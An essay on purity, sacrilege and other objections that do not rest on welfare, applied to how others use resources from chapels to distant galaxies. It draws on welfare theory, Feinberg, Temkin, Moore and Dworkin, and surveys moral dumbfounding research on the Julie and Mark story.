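# Purity, sacrilege and other non-welfare objections to how others use resources

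## Disagreement over what others do with their share

People may object to how someone else uses land, money or a body because the use harms somebody. They also object to uses they find degrading, defiling or sacrilegious, and many still object once they are satisfied that nobody is worse off. For example, if a buyer turns a disused chapel into a nightclub, a neighbour may complain about the noise. Thicker walls would resolve her complaint, but not that of a former parishioner who objects to people drinking where the altar stood.

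Moral and political philosophers have long disagreed about how much weight the parishioner's complaint deserves. It might show that the buyer is doing something wrong, count against the nightclub without settling the matter, or count for nothing. The same question has recently come up in work on the long-term future, where the disputed property is galaxies.

### Dividing space between people who disagree

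Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025) argue in *No Easy Eutopia* that widespread settlement of other star systems looks feasible and even likely if humanity survives, and that an industrial explosion driven by AI could bring it about within years or decades. The early period matters most, because the first settlers would take essentially everything that will ever be available. In *Better Futures*, the series that includes this essay, MacAskill (2025) reasons that a solar system may be easier to defend than to seize, so the first wave of the fastest probes could permanently hold almost everything available.

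Dividing up space on a first-come, first-served basis might leave it with very few owners. Giving equal shares to everyone alive at the time, with little chance to trade, would put many resources in the hands of people who have no use for them, would waste them or want them for something harmful. Moorhouse and MacAskill conclude that any allocation will probably look catastrophic from some moral point of view. Some people would find every allocation catastrophic. Certain environmentalists, and people whose ethics centres on preventing suffering, might regard settlement itself as the disaster and want to keep most of the reachable cosmos as a permanent nature preserve. Someone who thinks a planet of flourishing lives is better than barren rock would call that preserve a colossal waste.

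Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that people of many persuasions already see a moral catastrophe around them, meaning a large loss of value, whether or not anyone has done wrong. They list present-day examples in a table. On most religious views, most people on Earth follow the wrong faith or none, and spiritual values are wearing away. On conservative morality, most people violate norms of sexual propriety, fewer marry and have children, and gambling and drug use are common. For environmentalists, the catastrophe is climate change, ruined ecosystems and the loss of species. None of this implies that the world is worse than extinction, or even that it has got worse. Much of what troubles the religious believer and the conservative is what people freely do with their own lives. A conservative who deplores gambling may be thinking of the families it ruins, or may think it base even among people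 who can afford to lose.

MacAskill notes that people who held some once-common outlooks would judge the present even more harshly. Many of them cared most that their own religion, nation or empire should dominate, and a person who wants that will not settle for a share, however large.

For everyone else, the natural remedy is to give each side its own region. *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), which the same two authors wrote for the research organisation Forethought, gives an example. Most people in it would be nearly satisfied by a "common-sense utopia", in which a hundred billion people at any time are wonderfully happy and free to do almost anything that does not harm others, and Earth is restored as a natural paradise. A smaller group are total utilitarians, who rate a future by the sum of welfare in it and so want as much welfare as possible. The first group takes the Milky Way,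 and the utilitarians take every other accessible galaxy. Since about 20 billion galaxies are accessible, the utilitarians give up roughly one part in 20 billion, while the others give up space they had little use for. Each side gets a future it considers very close to the best possible. They could arrange this through moral trade, an exchange that each side thinks makes the world morally better, and could agree to it while all the galaxies were still out of reach.

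The essay *Stratified Utopia*, posted on the forum LessWrong, describes a future with the same structure but more layers, in which ordinary values govern the resources near Earth and exotic values govern distant galaxies and the far future. It gives something like this about a 5% chance. One of its premises is that when different values attach to different resources, each resource goes to whoever values it most.

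Schemes that give one group the Milky Way and utilitarians everything else assume that the first group cares almost entirely about what happens in its own galaxy. But suppose its members judge the whole by something like *G*(*x*) − *B*(*y*), where *x* is what happens in the Milky Way, *y* is what happens everywhere else, *G* is the good they see at home and *B* is the evil they see elsewhere. Giving them the Milky Way then secures *G* but leaves *B* to utilitarians, who have no reason to keep it small. Utilitarians give up little in this bargain because their share is so large, but the size of that share makes the bargain dreadful for the first group.

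A critic who thinks a distant practice is bad has more reason to object to it than one who thinks it is merely worthless. Moorhouse and MacAskill imagine a future full of "happiness machines", beings in a state of bliss without meaningful autonomy or growth. Someone who thinks such lives merely lack value can be indifferent to a galaxy full of them, unless she has a better use for the galaxy. But a critic who thinks they degrade what a mind should be would prefer a galaxy with no life in it.

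Objecting to how others use their shares is different from objecting to the size of the shares. *Contra AI 2040 on Permanent Inequality*, another LessWrong post, makes the second kind of objection. It criticizes a scenario in which the distribution of wealth from before the arrival of artificial general intelligence becomes permanent property rights over cosmic resources, with a permanent underclass that is rich by present standards. That objection could stand even if every owner used their galaxies admirably. The critic of the happiness machines, by contrast, may have no complaint about her own share but object to what her neighbour does with his.

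### Welfare

Whether a practice harms anyone depends on what makes a life go well. Welfare, or well-being, is how well a being's life goes for that being. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* distinguishes this from other kinds of goodness with the example of a Vermeer painting. The painting's serenity is a kind of goodness, but it is not good *for* the painting, though contemplating it may be good for somebody. If there can be goodness that is good for no one, perhaps there can also be badness that is bad for no one, and a person who objects to an act as sacrilege may be claiming that the act is bad in this way.

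Philosophers usually sort theories of welfare into three groups. Hedonists hold that welfare is the greatest balance of pleasure over pain. The best-known objection is Robert Nozick's. In 1974 he imagined a machine that would give its user whatever experiences she thought most valuable, such as writing a great novel, without her knowing she was on it. He thought plugging in would be a mistake and concluded that something besides experience must matter to how a life goes. Hedonists can reply that people get more pleasure by valuing real activities for their own sake, which would explain why plugging in seems like a mistake without showing that it is one. According to the encyclopedia, hedonism shouldn't be dismissed after only a quick look at this case.

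On the preference-satisfaction theory (the encyclopedia's term is "desire theories"), a person's life goes well to the extent that she gets what she wants. The would-be novelist wanted to write a novel, and on the machine she has not written one. Because people want odd and damaging things, defenders have refined the theory, for instance by counting only what a person would want if she knew all the relevant facts. John Rawls described a case that is hard even for that version, in which a brilliant and fully informed mathematician wants above all to count the blades of grass on Harvard's lawns. Some say that counting grass really is the best life for her.

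Objective list theorists hold that certain things, such as knowledge and friendship, make a life better apart from any pleasure they bring or desire they satisfy. The standard complaint is that this is elitist, since it implies that something can be good for people who neither want nor enjoy it. Some theorists therefore count these things only when the person also enjoys or wants them.

The choice between these theories makes little practical difference today, because money, education and health help people on all of them. Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that this agreement depends on current circumstances. A civilisation able to design new kinds of beings could produce some that live in bliss without knowledge or friendship, and others that have every preference satisfied but few good experiences. Which theory is true would then determine whether such a being is well off, and so whether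 a critic can say that someone has harmed it. What the critic may do about it is a separate question. As the encyclopedia observes, a person can hold a very demanding view of what is good for people and still accept a strict liberal ban on interfering with their lives for their own good.

### Weight and veto

A welfare objection is that a practice makes some being worse off. A non-welfare objection would stand even if no being were made worse off, and may be based on rights, equality, diversity or purity. A purity objection is a non-welfare objection that a practice is degrading, defiling or sacrilegious in itself. Purity and welfare objections can be hard to tell apart, since a critic may speak of degradation and mean harm. Some philosophers are welfarists, who believe that well-being is the only value and so give no weight to a complaint of defilement alone.

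Anyone who thinks such a complaint has force needs to say how much, and of what sort. An objection has weight if it counts against a practice but other considerations can outweigh it, and it has a veto if it forbids the practice whatever the reasons in its favour. In the chapel example, if the parishioner's complaint has weight, it might be enough to stop a nightclub that could as easily open down the road but not a hospital that has no other possible site, whereas a veto would stop both.

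An objection can carry so much weight that it looks like a veto. Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest, as a toy model, that the value of a future may be the product of several factors, each scored between 0 and 1, so that one very low score makes the total value low. MacAskill gives six scores, five of them 0.87 or higher and one of 0.03. Their average is 0.78, but their product is about 0.02. Suppose the low score measures dignity. The indignity then removes nearly all of this future's value, but it is still a weight, because a future worth 0.02 is better than one worth 0.01. A veto would rule the future out regardless of its total value.

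Vetoes also deprive people of things they want. Forethought notes that under majority rule, a majority could ban goods that it values little but a minority values highly. MacAskill gives the example of MDMA and psychedelic drugs. Most rich countries treat distributing them as a crime, although they are arguably not very harmful to society and matter a great deal to some people. And vetoes can rule out every option, as they would if the environmentalist could forbid settling space and her opponent could forbid leaving it empty.

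### Four uses of a distant region

A group might fairly acquire a region of a distant galaxy, and a critic might object from her own region of the Milky Way. Nothing the group does will affect her except through news of it, and even that may be hard to get. Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* points out that, seen from space, computers running blissful minds plausibly look much the same as computers running copies of an ordinary person. It also treats it as statistically inevitable that, among billions of galaxies whose cultures slowly drift apart, some star systems will go badly wrong. So the critic may want inspectors first, and inspectors sent to look for cruelty will also report whatever else they find.

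Suppose first that they find the group torturing minds. She may demand that it stop. Owning a region does not give anyone the right to make its inhabitants suffer, and even the very permissive common-sense utopia lets people live freely only if they do not harm others. She can make this demand without claiming that torture defiles anything, though how far she may go in enforcing it is a further question.

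Next the group gives up torture and fills the region with blissful wireheads, beings who get pleasure from direct stimulation of their minds' reward systems instead of from activities in the world. Nobody suffers, and a hedonist might envy them. The critic can reasonably ask whether the wireheads agreed to this and whether they have lost something that would have made their lives better. If the answers satisfy her but she is still appalled, what may she ask for?

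The group then makes willing servants, minds with moral status that want to serve and enjoy it. The servants would probably ask the critic to leave them alone. Moorhouse and MacAskill raise the possibility that owning such a being is wrong in itself, even if it enjoys its life and wants to do its work. Forethought adds that designers could make such minds never complain, so their silence is weak evidence that nothing is wrong. The critic might object to defend the servants' rights, or because she finds the arrangement base. In the second case, she would not be objecting on anyone's behalf.

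Last, the group dismantles an uninhabited moon for building material. The critic's people hold the moon sacred and consider this sacrilege. No one in the region minds, and the moon has no welfare to lose. If anyone is worse off, it is the critic and her people, who may grieve when they hear of it. She could claim only that her objection has some weight and demand that the group use another moon if one is available, or she could claim a veto and demand that they leave this one alone however much they lose by it.

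## Sorting an objection by who, if anyone, is made worse off

When the critic in the Milky Way hears about the wireheads or the dismantled moon, she may say only that it is appalling. Anyone who has to judge her complaint needs to know more than that, and she may not have asked herself what she means. Five questions, taken in order, separate most of the possibilities:

1. Is some being worse off than it would otherwise have been?
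2. Does the practice wrong someone who is no worse off for it?
3. Would the complaint survive if everyone involved had given full and informed consent?
4. Would it survive if no outsider ever learned of the practice?
5. Does it grow with the number of beings involved?

### Putting the questions to a complaint

If the answer to the first question is yes, the objection is at least partly about welfare. One outburst may contain several complaints, so the judge sets the welfare part aside and asks the next question about whatever is left.

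Suppose a landlord lets himself into a tenant's flat while she is at work, reads her diary and puts it back where it was. She never finds out, and it makes no difference to her life. Most people still think he has wronged her. This is a rights objection, and it belongs to the tenant in particular, since she is the one who could demand an apology if she knew.

If she had told him he could read it, there would be nothing to complain about. Purity objections still apply when someone consents, but so do some others. People agree to things that are bad for them, so a worry about their welfare may remain. And many philosophers think nobody can sign away certain rights, such as the right not to be a slave.

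The question about outsiders identifies harm from distress. The former parishioner is miserable because somebody told her about the nightclub, and she would not have grieved otherwise. But if asked whether she would be content for the nightclub to operate without her knowing, she would probably say no. In that case, her complaint is about the chapel and not only about her own feelings.

Numbers are the last test because they are the least reliable. Torturing ten thousand minds is worse than torturing ten, and reading ten people's diaries is worse than reading one. The parishioner probably doesn't think a full dance floor defiles the altar a hundred times as much as three people with a bottle of wine. But she may well think two desecrated chapels are worse than one, so the judge should count the beings involved, not the acts. Even then, a complaint may fail to grow as more beings are involved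 only because the person making it has trouble feeling the difference between large numbers.

The psychologist Jonathan Haidt wrote a story whose details answer several of these questions. Two siblings, Julie and Mark, sleep together once on holiday in France. As Kronqvist and Elgabsi (2023) point out in *Dumbfounded by the Facts?*, each detail blocks an objection. The pair use two kinds of contraception, so there should be no child. Both agree to it and enjoy it, they feel closer afterwards, they tell nobody, and French law allows it. A reader who still objects can't do so on behalf of anyone made worse off. Kronqvist and Elgabsi reply that she may still have a reason to object, because the fact that the two are brother and sister may itself be what makes it wrong. Their reply is fair, since the five questions sort complaints by who is affected, and a complaint on nobody's behalf might still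 be a good one.

### Evils that give nobody a grievance

The legal philosopher Joel Feinberg built a similar classification in *Harmless Wrongdoing* (1988), the last volume of his work on the moral limits of the criminal law. He used "evil" very broadly, to mean anything we have reason to regret. Some evils give a particular person a grievance, because somebody has wrongfully harmed or offended her. Other evils give nobody a grievance. For example, a boxer who knew the risks has no grievance against the opponent who breaks his jaw. Arguably, a child also has no grievance against parents who knew that any child they conceived that month would have a serious disability, if her life is worth living, because she would never have existed had they waited.

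In both of those cases the evil still has to do with how somebody's life goes, but Feinberg's free-floating evils would be evils even if they affected nobody's interests and gave nobody cause to complain. His examples include broken taboos, private breaches of conventional sexual morality, impure thoughts, and some unfair gains that leave nobody worse off. An evil can therefore be free-floating without being a matter of purity. Someone who profits unfairly from another's bad luck, without making it worse, has done something unjust but hardly unclean.

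A person can believe in free-floating evils without wanting laws against them. In *Some Unswept Debris from the Hart-Devlin Debate*, Feinberg (1987) defines liberalism as the view that the only legitimate reason for a criminal prohibition is to prevent harm or offence to people other than the actor. Its rival, legal moralism, holds that the state may sometimes also forbid acts because they are inherently immoral, even if they neither harm nor offend anyone who has not consented. The two views disagree about what the state may do, so a liberal can still think Julie and Mark did something terrible.

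### Whether anything can be bad for nobody

The quickest way to dismiss a free-floating evil is to ask how something can be bad if it is bad for nobody. In *Equality, Priority, and the Levelling Down Objection*, Temkin calls the principle behind this question the Slogan. As he states it, one situation cannot be worse than another in any respect unless it is worse for someone in some respect.

Temkin's own interest is in equality. If half the people in a world are blind and somebody puts out the eyes of the rest, the blind gain nothing and the sighted lose a great deal. Anyone who values equality for its own sake must say that the result is better in one way, a conclusion many people find abominable. Temkin thinks their reaction draws much of its force from the Slogan, the principle that one situation can't be better or worse than another in any way unless it is better or worse for someone.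 He finds the same principle in economics, behind the belief that it is irrational to pass up a change that helps some people and harms nobody, and among critics of rights who see nothing bad in a violation that harms no one.

He first argues against the Slogan with a case adapted from Derek Parfit. A generation can use up its resources and have children now, or conserve its resources and have different children a few years later. If it uses them up, the parents live well and their children less well. Those children are not worse off, since otherwise they would never have existed. So the spendthrift policy is worse for nobody, yet it surely is worse. A defender can reply that the Slogan does not apply where our choices determine who exists.

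That is a large exception, because it covers every decision to create a new kind of mind. These decisions also show a gap in the test of whether anyone is made worse off. If somebody makes a mind whose life is miserable, that mind is not worse off than it would have been, because it would not otherwise have existed. It would be perverse to conclude that nobody can object on grounds of welfare, so this complaint should be grouped with the welfare objections.

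Temkin then gives an example in which the same people exist either way. In one afterlife the saints fare better than the sinners, as they deserve. In another the sinners fare better than the saints, although this afterlife is worse for nobody. He thinks most people would find something bad about the most evil mass murderers doing better than the most benign saints. A defender of the Slogan could either give up the idea that people should fare as they deserve or insist that injustice is always bad for somebody, whatever else happens to them.

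In Temkin's view, this second reply saves the Slogan "only by robbing it of its teeth". An egalitarian could make the same reply about inequality, and the parishioner could make it about sacrilege by claiming that living near a defiled altar is bad for a person, however contented that person is. Every purity objection would then become a welfare objection, and the five questions would no longer distinguish the two. The judge therefore has to define "worse off" before hearing the complaint, and neither side should be free to broaden the definition afterwards.

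Counting every wish as part of a person's welfare would raise the same problem. Temkin describes Jean, who strongly wants certain graves to be well tended and has a much weaker wish for some sun-tan oil. Liz can satisfy either wish with equal ease. Most people would say that, other things equal, she should see to the graves, but it does not follow that this would be good for Jean. In another of Parfit's cases, a man meets a stranger with what seems to be a fatal disease, badly wants him to recover, and then forgets about him. Much later the stranger is cured. It is hard to believe that the cure makes the man's own life go better.

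Temkin thinks the two cases together suggest that satisfying a wish can make the world better without making the wisher better off. If every thwarted wish made the wisher worse off, the critic would be a victim of everything she deplored, including things she never heard about. So the judge should count only wishes that concern a person's own life. Ronald Dworkin called wishes about what others have or do external preferences, and whether they should count at all is a separate question. The line between the two kinds of wish is not sharp. Temkin treats a desire bound up with someone's deepest projects as one about her own life, and a priest who gave forty years to the chapel may well be worse off when it becomes a nightclub.

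*Teleological egalitarianism vs. the slogan*, a reply to Temkin, defends the principle by arguing that freedom, autonomy, virtue and rights can all be understood in terms of how people are affected, while equality of outcome cannot. The tenant could then keep her complaint about the diary. The objection from sacrilege would presumably fail, as the one from equality does, unless the critic says that defiling something corrupts the person who does it, which is a claim about virtue. Temkin's own examples show that asking "bad for whom?" does not necessarily refute the critic, but they give no reason to think that sacrilege in particular is bad.

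### Two worlds that nobody sees

G. E. Moore had tried a more extreme case in *Principia Ethica* (1903). Henry Sidgwick, a utilitarian, had claimed that no one would think it rational to aim at beauty in nature that no human could ever contemplate. Moore replied that he did. He asked his readers to imagine the most beautiful world they could, with mountains, rivers and sunsets, and then the ugliest, a single heap of filth. Nobody has ever lived in or seen either world, and nobody ever can. Moore thought it better that the beautiful world should exist. He added that if we could bring about nothing better, we would have a duty to make the world more beautiful.

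Readers disputed Moore's claim that a beautiful world is better than a filthy one, even if nobody sees either, as much as anything in *Principia Ethica*, and he did not keep to it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moore's Moral Philosophy* (2005), later passages of the book allow that beauty on its own has little value and perhaps none. In *Ethics* (1912) he implicitly denied that it has any, because he held that every intrinsic good involves some state of consciousness. His example is also weakened by the fact that nobody can compare the two worlds without picturing them. Each reader therefore imagines seeing them, although Moore specified that nobody does, and a heap of filth is unpleasant to picture. Still, some environmental philosophers hold a view close to his early one, that features of nature have value apart from anyone's awareness of them.

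Even if Moore's original view was right and his ugly world is bad, it is bad because it is ugly. It is not an example of sacrilege, because nobody has defiled anything there.

### Dworkin on what makes things sacred

Dworkin (1993), in *Life's Dominion*, tried to explain why people who condemn abortion and people who would permit it can both regard it as a grave matter. He thought most people on both sides share a "detached" conviction that human life is intrinsically valuable, which does not depend on the foetus having rights or interests. Opponents often say that a foetus has a right to life, but the London Review of Books' review reports that Dworkin found it scarcely intelligible that an organism which has never had a mental life should have interests. Another review, First Things' *Getting It Wrong*, lists some of the other things he considered intrinsically valuable, including works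 of art, traditional crafts, flags and endangered species.

Something sacred in Dworkin's sense has value once it exists, but this does not mean we should want more of it. People who treat human life as sacred honour the creative investment in a life that has already begun, so they can regret the ending of a life and see nothing to regret in contraception. Evolution, or God, has made the embryo, and an adult is also partly the work of her parents, her culture and her own choices. On this view, a death is a waste when it frustrates that investment.

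Dworkin thought this explained why most people think it worse when an adolescent dies than when an infant does, though the infant loses more years of life. He suggested that if they graphed how bad a death is at each age, the line would rise from birth to late childhood or early adolescence, stay level until at least early middle age, and then fall towards extreme old age.

He treated all this as separate from rights. Murdering a depressed and disabled eighty-year-old is as wicked as murdering anyone else, but a young person's death may be a greater waste. So a single killing can prompt an objection on the victim's behalf and a separate objection to the waste, which is made on nobody's behalf.

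Dworkin's separation of waste from personal misfortune is not as clean as he made it look. He counted an adolescent's own ambitions and plans among the investments that her death frustrates, and losing those seems bad for *her*. den Hartogh (1997), in *The values of life*, objects that Dworkin fails to distinguish two kinds of value a thing can have for a person: being something she wants or enjoys, and objectively contributing to her well-being. If we count objective well-being, much of what Dworkin calls waste looks like ordinary misfortune. An early embryo is a better example of Dworkin's idea, because nothing can yet matter to it. A reviewer in The New York Review of Books suspected that many people would call human life intrinsically valuable, but few would clearly separate that belief from their other beliefs about killing.

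Dworkin's account suits sacrilege better than degradation. It can explain why someone would mourn a moon that took nature billions of years to make, but it is harder to say what creative investment Julie and Mark have frustrated.

### Telling purity from equality, desert, diversity and nature

An objection that remains after all five questions is a purity objection, unless the critic is troubled by something else that concerns nobody's welfare. The questions should already have ruled out objections based on rights, but possibly not those based on equality, desert, diversity or the value of nature, so each of these needs a further check.

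Objections based on equality compare people. Temkin's non-instrumental egalitarian objects when some people are worse off than others through no fault or choice of their own, but not when everyone has the same. Someone who finds wireheading degrading would still object if everyone did it. Objections based on desert depend on how people behaved earlier, so an objection to sinners enjoying their afterlife would not apply if they had lived morally better lives.

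An objection to losing diversity depends on what else exists. Someone may be sorry that the last speakers of a language are switching to a more useful one, even though they switch freely and gain by it. She would be less sorry if a dozen closely related languages were thriving. The parishioner, however, objects just as strongly when there are other chapels nearby.

The value of nature is harder to distinguish from purity, because the same person often cares about both. One test is to imagine the same loss with nobody causing it. If an asteroid had broken up the sacred moon, the critic's people would have lost it just as completely, but nobody would have committed sacrilege. Someone who valued the moon as an untouched landscape should regret its loss about as much whether an asteroid or the builders caused it. A purity objection is usually to what somebody did, and to the contempt or baseness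 in doing it. This test can also fail, since in some religious traditions an accident can pollute a person or a place.

The line between rights objections and purity objections is least clear when the objection appeals to human dignity. Suppose a bar pays a man with dwarfism to let customers throw him across a padded room. He likes the money and doesn't want other people to interfere. A critic says this is an affront to human dignity. She may mean each person's standing, which gives him a claim that others not treat him as a thing. That is a rights objection, and if she thinks he cannot waive the right, his consent does not answer it. Or she may mean the dignity of humanity as such, which he fails to uphold by taking the job. She is then objecting to his conduct too, and her objection is one of purity.

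The judge could ask her whether the bar owes the man an apology or whether he ought to be ashamed of himself. Some critics will say both or won't know, and then it is better to leave the objection unsorted than to pick the reading that is easier to dismiss.

### Nine objections sorted

The table puts nine objections through the questions. The last three each contain two complaints, which have a row apiece.

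| Objection | Anyone worse off? | Anyone wronged? | Survives consent? | Survives secrecy? | Grows with number of beings? | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A landlord read his tenant's diary | No | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Rights |
| A few people own nearly every galaxy; the rest are rich but own none | Not necessarily | Disputed | No, if all chose it freely | Yes | Yes | Equality |
| A mass murderer is happier than any saint | No | Perhaps his victims | Yes | Yes | Yes | Desert |
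| The last speakers of a language are giving it up | No | No | Yes | Yes | No | Diversity |
| An owner flattened a beautiful, lifeless valley that nobody visits | No | No | Yes | Yes | No | Value of nature |
| People drink where the altar stood | No | No | Yes | Yes | No | Purity |
| Kidney sales: poor sellers fall ill | Yes | Perhaps | In part | Yes | Yes | Welfare |
| Kidney sales: a body is not merchandise | No | No | Yes | Yes | Perhaps | Purity |
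| Throwing the man: he may break his neck | Yes | Perhaps | In part | Yes | Yes | Welfare |
| Throwing the man: it is an affront to dignity | No | Disputed | Yes | Yes | Disputed | Rights or purity |
| Breaking up the moon: its worshippers grieve | Yes | Perhaps | Yes | No | Yes | Welfare |
| Breaking up the moon: it was holy | No | Disputed | Yes | Yes | No | Purity |

Some of these answers depend on the details of the story. If the owners of the galaxies had taken them from the others, the others would be worse off, and the complaint would no longer be about equality alone. The critic of kidney sales may think a thousand sales are worse than one because each defiles another body, but her objection is still about purity, so the judge should not rely on numbers alone.

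The two complaints in a split objection usually need different remedies. Good medical care and a decent price might satisfy someone who worries about poor kidney sellers, but not someone who thinks bodies should never be sold. The group that wants the moon could spare the worshippers grief by keeping its demolition secret, but because the worshippers believe the moon is holy, they would probably regard the secrecy as a further insult.

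## Checking whether a purity objection hides a claim of harm

The five questions sort what a critic says, but she may not say, or even know, what is bothering her. A critic of kidney sales who insists that a body is not merchandise may be worried about poor sellers getting infected wounds. Another may predict infections because she expects people to ignore her if she only says that selling a kidney is vile.

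Psychologists have argued for about thirty years over whether people condemn acts they believe are harmless. If nobody did, every purity objection would be a badly expressed welfare objection, and a judge could settle it by finding out whether anyone is harmed.

### Flags, chickens and siblings

In 1993 Jonathan Haidt, Silvia Koller and Maria Dias told 360 well-off and poor adults and children in Brazil and the United States stories about offensive acts with no victim. In one, a woman cuts up her country's old flag and cleans the bathroom with the rags. In another, a man has sex with a dead chicken, then cooks and eats it. University students and other well-off Philadelphians mostly saw nothing morally wrong as long as nobody else suffered. Poorer people, especially in Brazil, tended to condemn the acts, and their feelings about a story predicted their moral judgement better than their beliefs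 about its harm did.

Two decades later, Royzman, Kim and Leeman (2015), in *The curious tale of Julie and Mark*, put the flag story to 26 students at the University of Pennsylvania. About a quarter called the woman's act morally wrong, and only one thought she should be punished. Those who objected had reasons, such as respect for what the flag stands for. By Haidt's own account, the poorer Brazilians had reasons too, because they took morality to include respect for authority, tradition and the natural order.

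Haidt, Fredrik Björklund and Scott Murphy (2000) looked for moral judgements that people hold without reasons. They interviewed 31 undergraduates at the University of Virginia about acts such as a one-night affair between the siblings Julie and Mark. The interviewer played devil's advocate, reminding students who mentioned birth defects that the pair used two kinds of contraception, and those who feared emotional damage that the pair felt closer afterwards. The share of students who said that what Julie and Mark did was OK rose from 20% at the start to 32% by the end. The rest still objected, and many said something like "I can't explain it, I just know it's wrong". The researchers called this moral dumbfounding, which they defined as stubborn and puzzled adherence to a moral judgement without supporting reasons. Haidt concluded that a flash of revulsion produces the judgement and that people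 look for reasons afterwards.

If he is right, a judge who asks a critic for her reasons will mostly hear things she has made up on the spot.

### Whether anyone believed the story

Royzman and colleagues suspected that the Virginia students had never believed the interviewer's assurances. They asked 24 students to rate parts of the story from 0 (not believable at all) to 100. The claim that Julie and Mark would keep their secret averaged 83, but the claim that their relationship would not suffer averaged 25, and the claim that there would be no bad consequences for them or those close to them averaged 20. No student rated every part of the story above 40.

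They then repeated the interview with 28 other students, 21 of whom disapproved. Students chose reasons from a printed list and could add their own. After the interviewer explained that no harm had occurred or would occur, nobody changed their verdict, but the average number of reasons chosen from the list fell from 2.0 to 0.3. Fifteen students picked the statement that they had no strong reason and just felt it was wrong, which looks like dumbfounding, but all 21 said at the end that they still could not believe the affair would have no bad consequences. When the interviewer pointed out the inconsistency to 17 of them, all agreed that they should not have dropped their reasons. Most said they had felt pressed to drop them, or had thought they were supposed to assume that nobody came to harm.

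The interviewer had changed what the students would say but had hardly changed their beliefs. Some students gave up reasons that the assurances did not address. Ten had said that incest breaks a moral rule, which remains true even if it turns out well, but seven of them later said they had no strong reason for their objection.

In the last study, 53 students completed three surveys over a semester. About two-thirds disapproved of what Julie and Mark did. Only 14 accepted both that no harm followed and that breaking a moral norm for fun is wrong only if it harms someone. Four of those 14 still disapproved, so the researchers interviewed them. One changed her verdict on the siblings, another gave up the principle, and a third explained that he had only been reporting what society thinks. That left one dumbfounded student in 53, a proportion not significantly different from zero.

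This does not prove that people condemn only what they think harmful. Royzman and his colleagues counted a student as having a reason if she thought that breaking a moral norm for fun is wrong even when nobody suffers, and 42% chose that view. A student who holds it is not dumbfounded, but her objection is not about welfare. But when these students were asked why norm-breaking is inherently wrong, about seven in ten cited bad consequences on a large scale. Perhaps they meant that siblings who sleep together generally damage themselves and their families, whatever happened to Julie and Mark. That would be a welfare objection to the practice, and a critic can keep it after conceding that one instance did no damage.

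### Harm that could have happened

A critic can also accept that nobody was harmed and still object because somebody might have been. Most people condemn a drunk driver who gets home safely. *A reason-based explanation for moral dumbfounding* (Stanley, Yin and Sinnott-Armstrong, 2019) proposed that people condemn Julie and Mark in the same way, for taking a risk, even though no harm resulted.

They first showed 238 Americans two stories online. In one, Julie and Mark are cousins. In the other, a laboratory assistant called Jennifer takes home some flesh from a donated corpse that is about to be cremated, cooks it thoroughly and eats it. The more likely people thought it was that the act could have led to harm, the more wrong they judged it. The correlation was 0.64 for the cousins and 0.42 for Jennifer. Two more experiments, each with about 200 people, used six stories in total and gave correlations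 from 0.54 to 0.63.

These figures alone don't settle whether perceived risk leads people to condemn an act. Disgust tracked condemnation more closely than perceived risk did in five of the six stories, and people who already condemn an act may rate it as riskier for that reason. So the researchers ran a further experiment with 636 people. Half read about three ways the act could have done harm, such as the contraception failing or the family finding out. The other half read about three irrelevant differences, such as the cousins going to Switzerland. On a seven-point scale, the reminder of possible harms raised the average wrongness rating from 4.57 to 5.04 for the cousins and from 6.11 to 6.46 for Jennifer.

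Thinking about risk makes people condemn an act more, though by less than half a point. People who had read about Switzerland still rated the cousins' behaviour above the middle of the scale. They may have thought of the risks unprompted or objected to something else, and the experiment cannot separate the two.

### Counting people who have no reason

The proportion of people who are dumbfounded varies widely with the story. Stanley and colleagues note that it ranged from 7% to 60% in an earlier study by Haidt and Matthew Hersh. It also depends on how researchers identify dumbfounding. In 2017 Cillian McHugh and colleagues proposed two measurable signs. The first is admitting to having no reason, and the second is giving a bare declaration ("it's just wrong") or a circular answer ("because it's incest"). The second sign is ambiguous, since someone who says that incest is just wrong may be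 briefly stating a moral rule.

An online questionnaire page can record whether people admit they have no reason for a moral judgment. After reading the counter-arguments, participants choose one of three answers: there is nothing wrong with the act, it is wrong and they can give a valid reason, or it is wrong but they can't think of a reason. *Reasons or rationalizations*, by McHugh, McGann and colleagues, used this page with the Julie and Mark story in three studies of 110, 111 and 502 people. In each study, between 17% and 19% chose the last answer, with no interviewer present whom they might have wanted to please.

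By the test Royzman and his colleagues used, most of these people had a reason, because they agreed with one when they saw it in print. McHugh and his colleagues objected that people readily agree with reasons that did not move them. For example, a man who skips a swim because he doesn't want to dry off afterwards will still agree, when told about a surfing competition, that the beach would have been crowded. They therefore counted a reason only if the participant had also given it in their own words beforehand. For reasons based on harm, they added a third test: whether the participant applied the same principle to boxing, contact sports and risky activities in general.

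The results for the 502 people depend heavily on the test.

| What it takes to count as having a reason | People left after removing those with a reason | Of these, chose "wrong, but I can't think of a reason" |
|---|---|---|
| No test applied | 502 | 88 |
| Agreeing with a harm-based or norm-based reason | 84 | 9 |
| Agreeing with it and having stated it unprompted | 294 | 52 |
| The same, and applying any harm-based reason consistently | 345 | 69 |

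Nine people out of 502 is 1.8%, almost the same rate as Royzman and colleagues' one student in 53. The two teams would therefore agree about most of the data, though they disagree about what it takes to have a reason.

McHugh and his colleagues have good evidence that agreement alone is too easy a test. Of the 125 people who said Julie and Mark did nothing wrong, 66 had agreed with a principle, or expressed a doubt about the story's harmlessness, that was supposed to explain why people condemn it. The boxing test seems too hard. Someone can sensibly worry about the risk that siblings run and accept the risk that boxers run, and in the study of 111 people only one passed. The figure of 52, about one participant in ten, looks like the fairest of the three. Even that may be too high, because people sometimes have a reason but can't find the words for it, particularly on a subject they have never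 discussed.

### Separate foundations or a single idea of harm

The dispute over Julie and Mark reflects two theories of moral judgement. Haidt and others defend moral foundations theory, according to which people judge conduct with several distinct mental systems, usually listed as harm, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. Assault triggers the harm system, while incest and drinking urine trigger the purity system. If this is right, a person can condemn an act as impure without any thought of harm, and a judge who keeps asking her who gets hurt is asking about the wrong thing.

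Kurt Gray and Chelsea Schein hold that all moral judgement is about harm. People compare an act with a mental template in which someone harms a vulnerable victim, and when a wrong has no obvious victim, they perceive one anyway. With Adrian Ward, they tested this in 2014 on acts such as having sex with a corpse or covering a Bible with faeces, and found that people quickly and automatically perceived harm in them. Royzman and colleagues allow that their own students may likewise have judged the siblings' affair wrong first and inferred from this that the siblings would be harmed.

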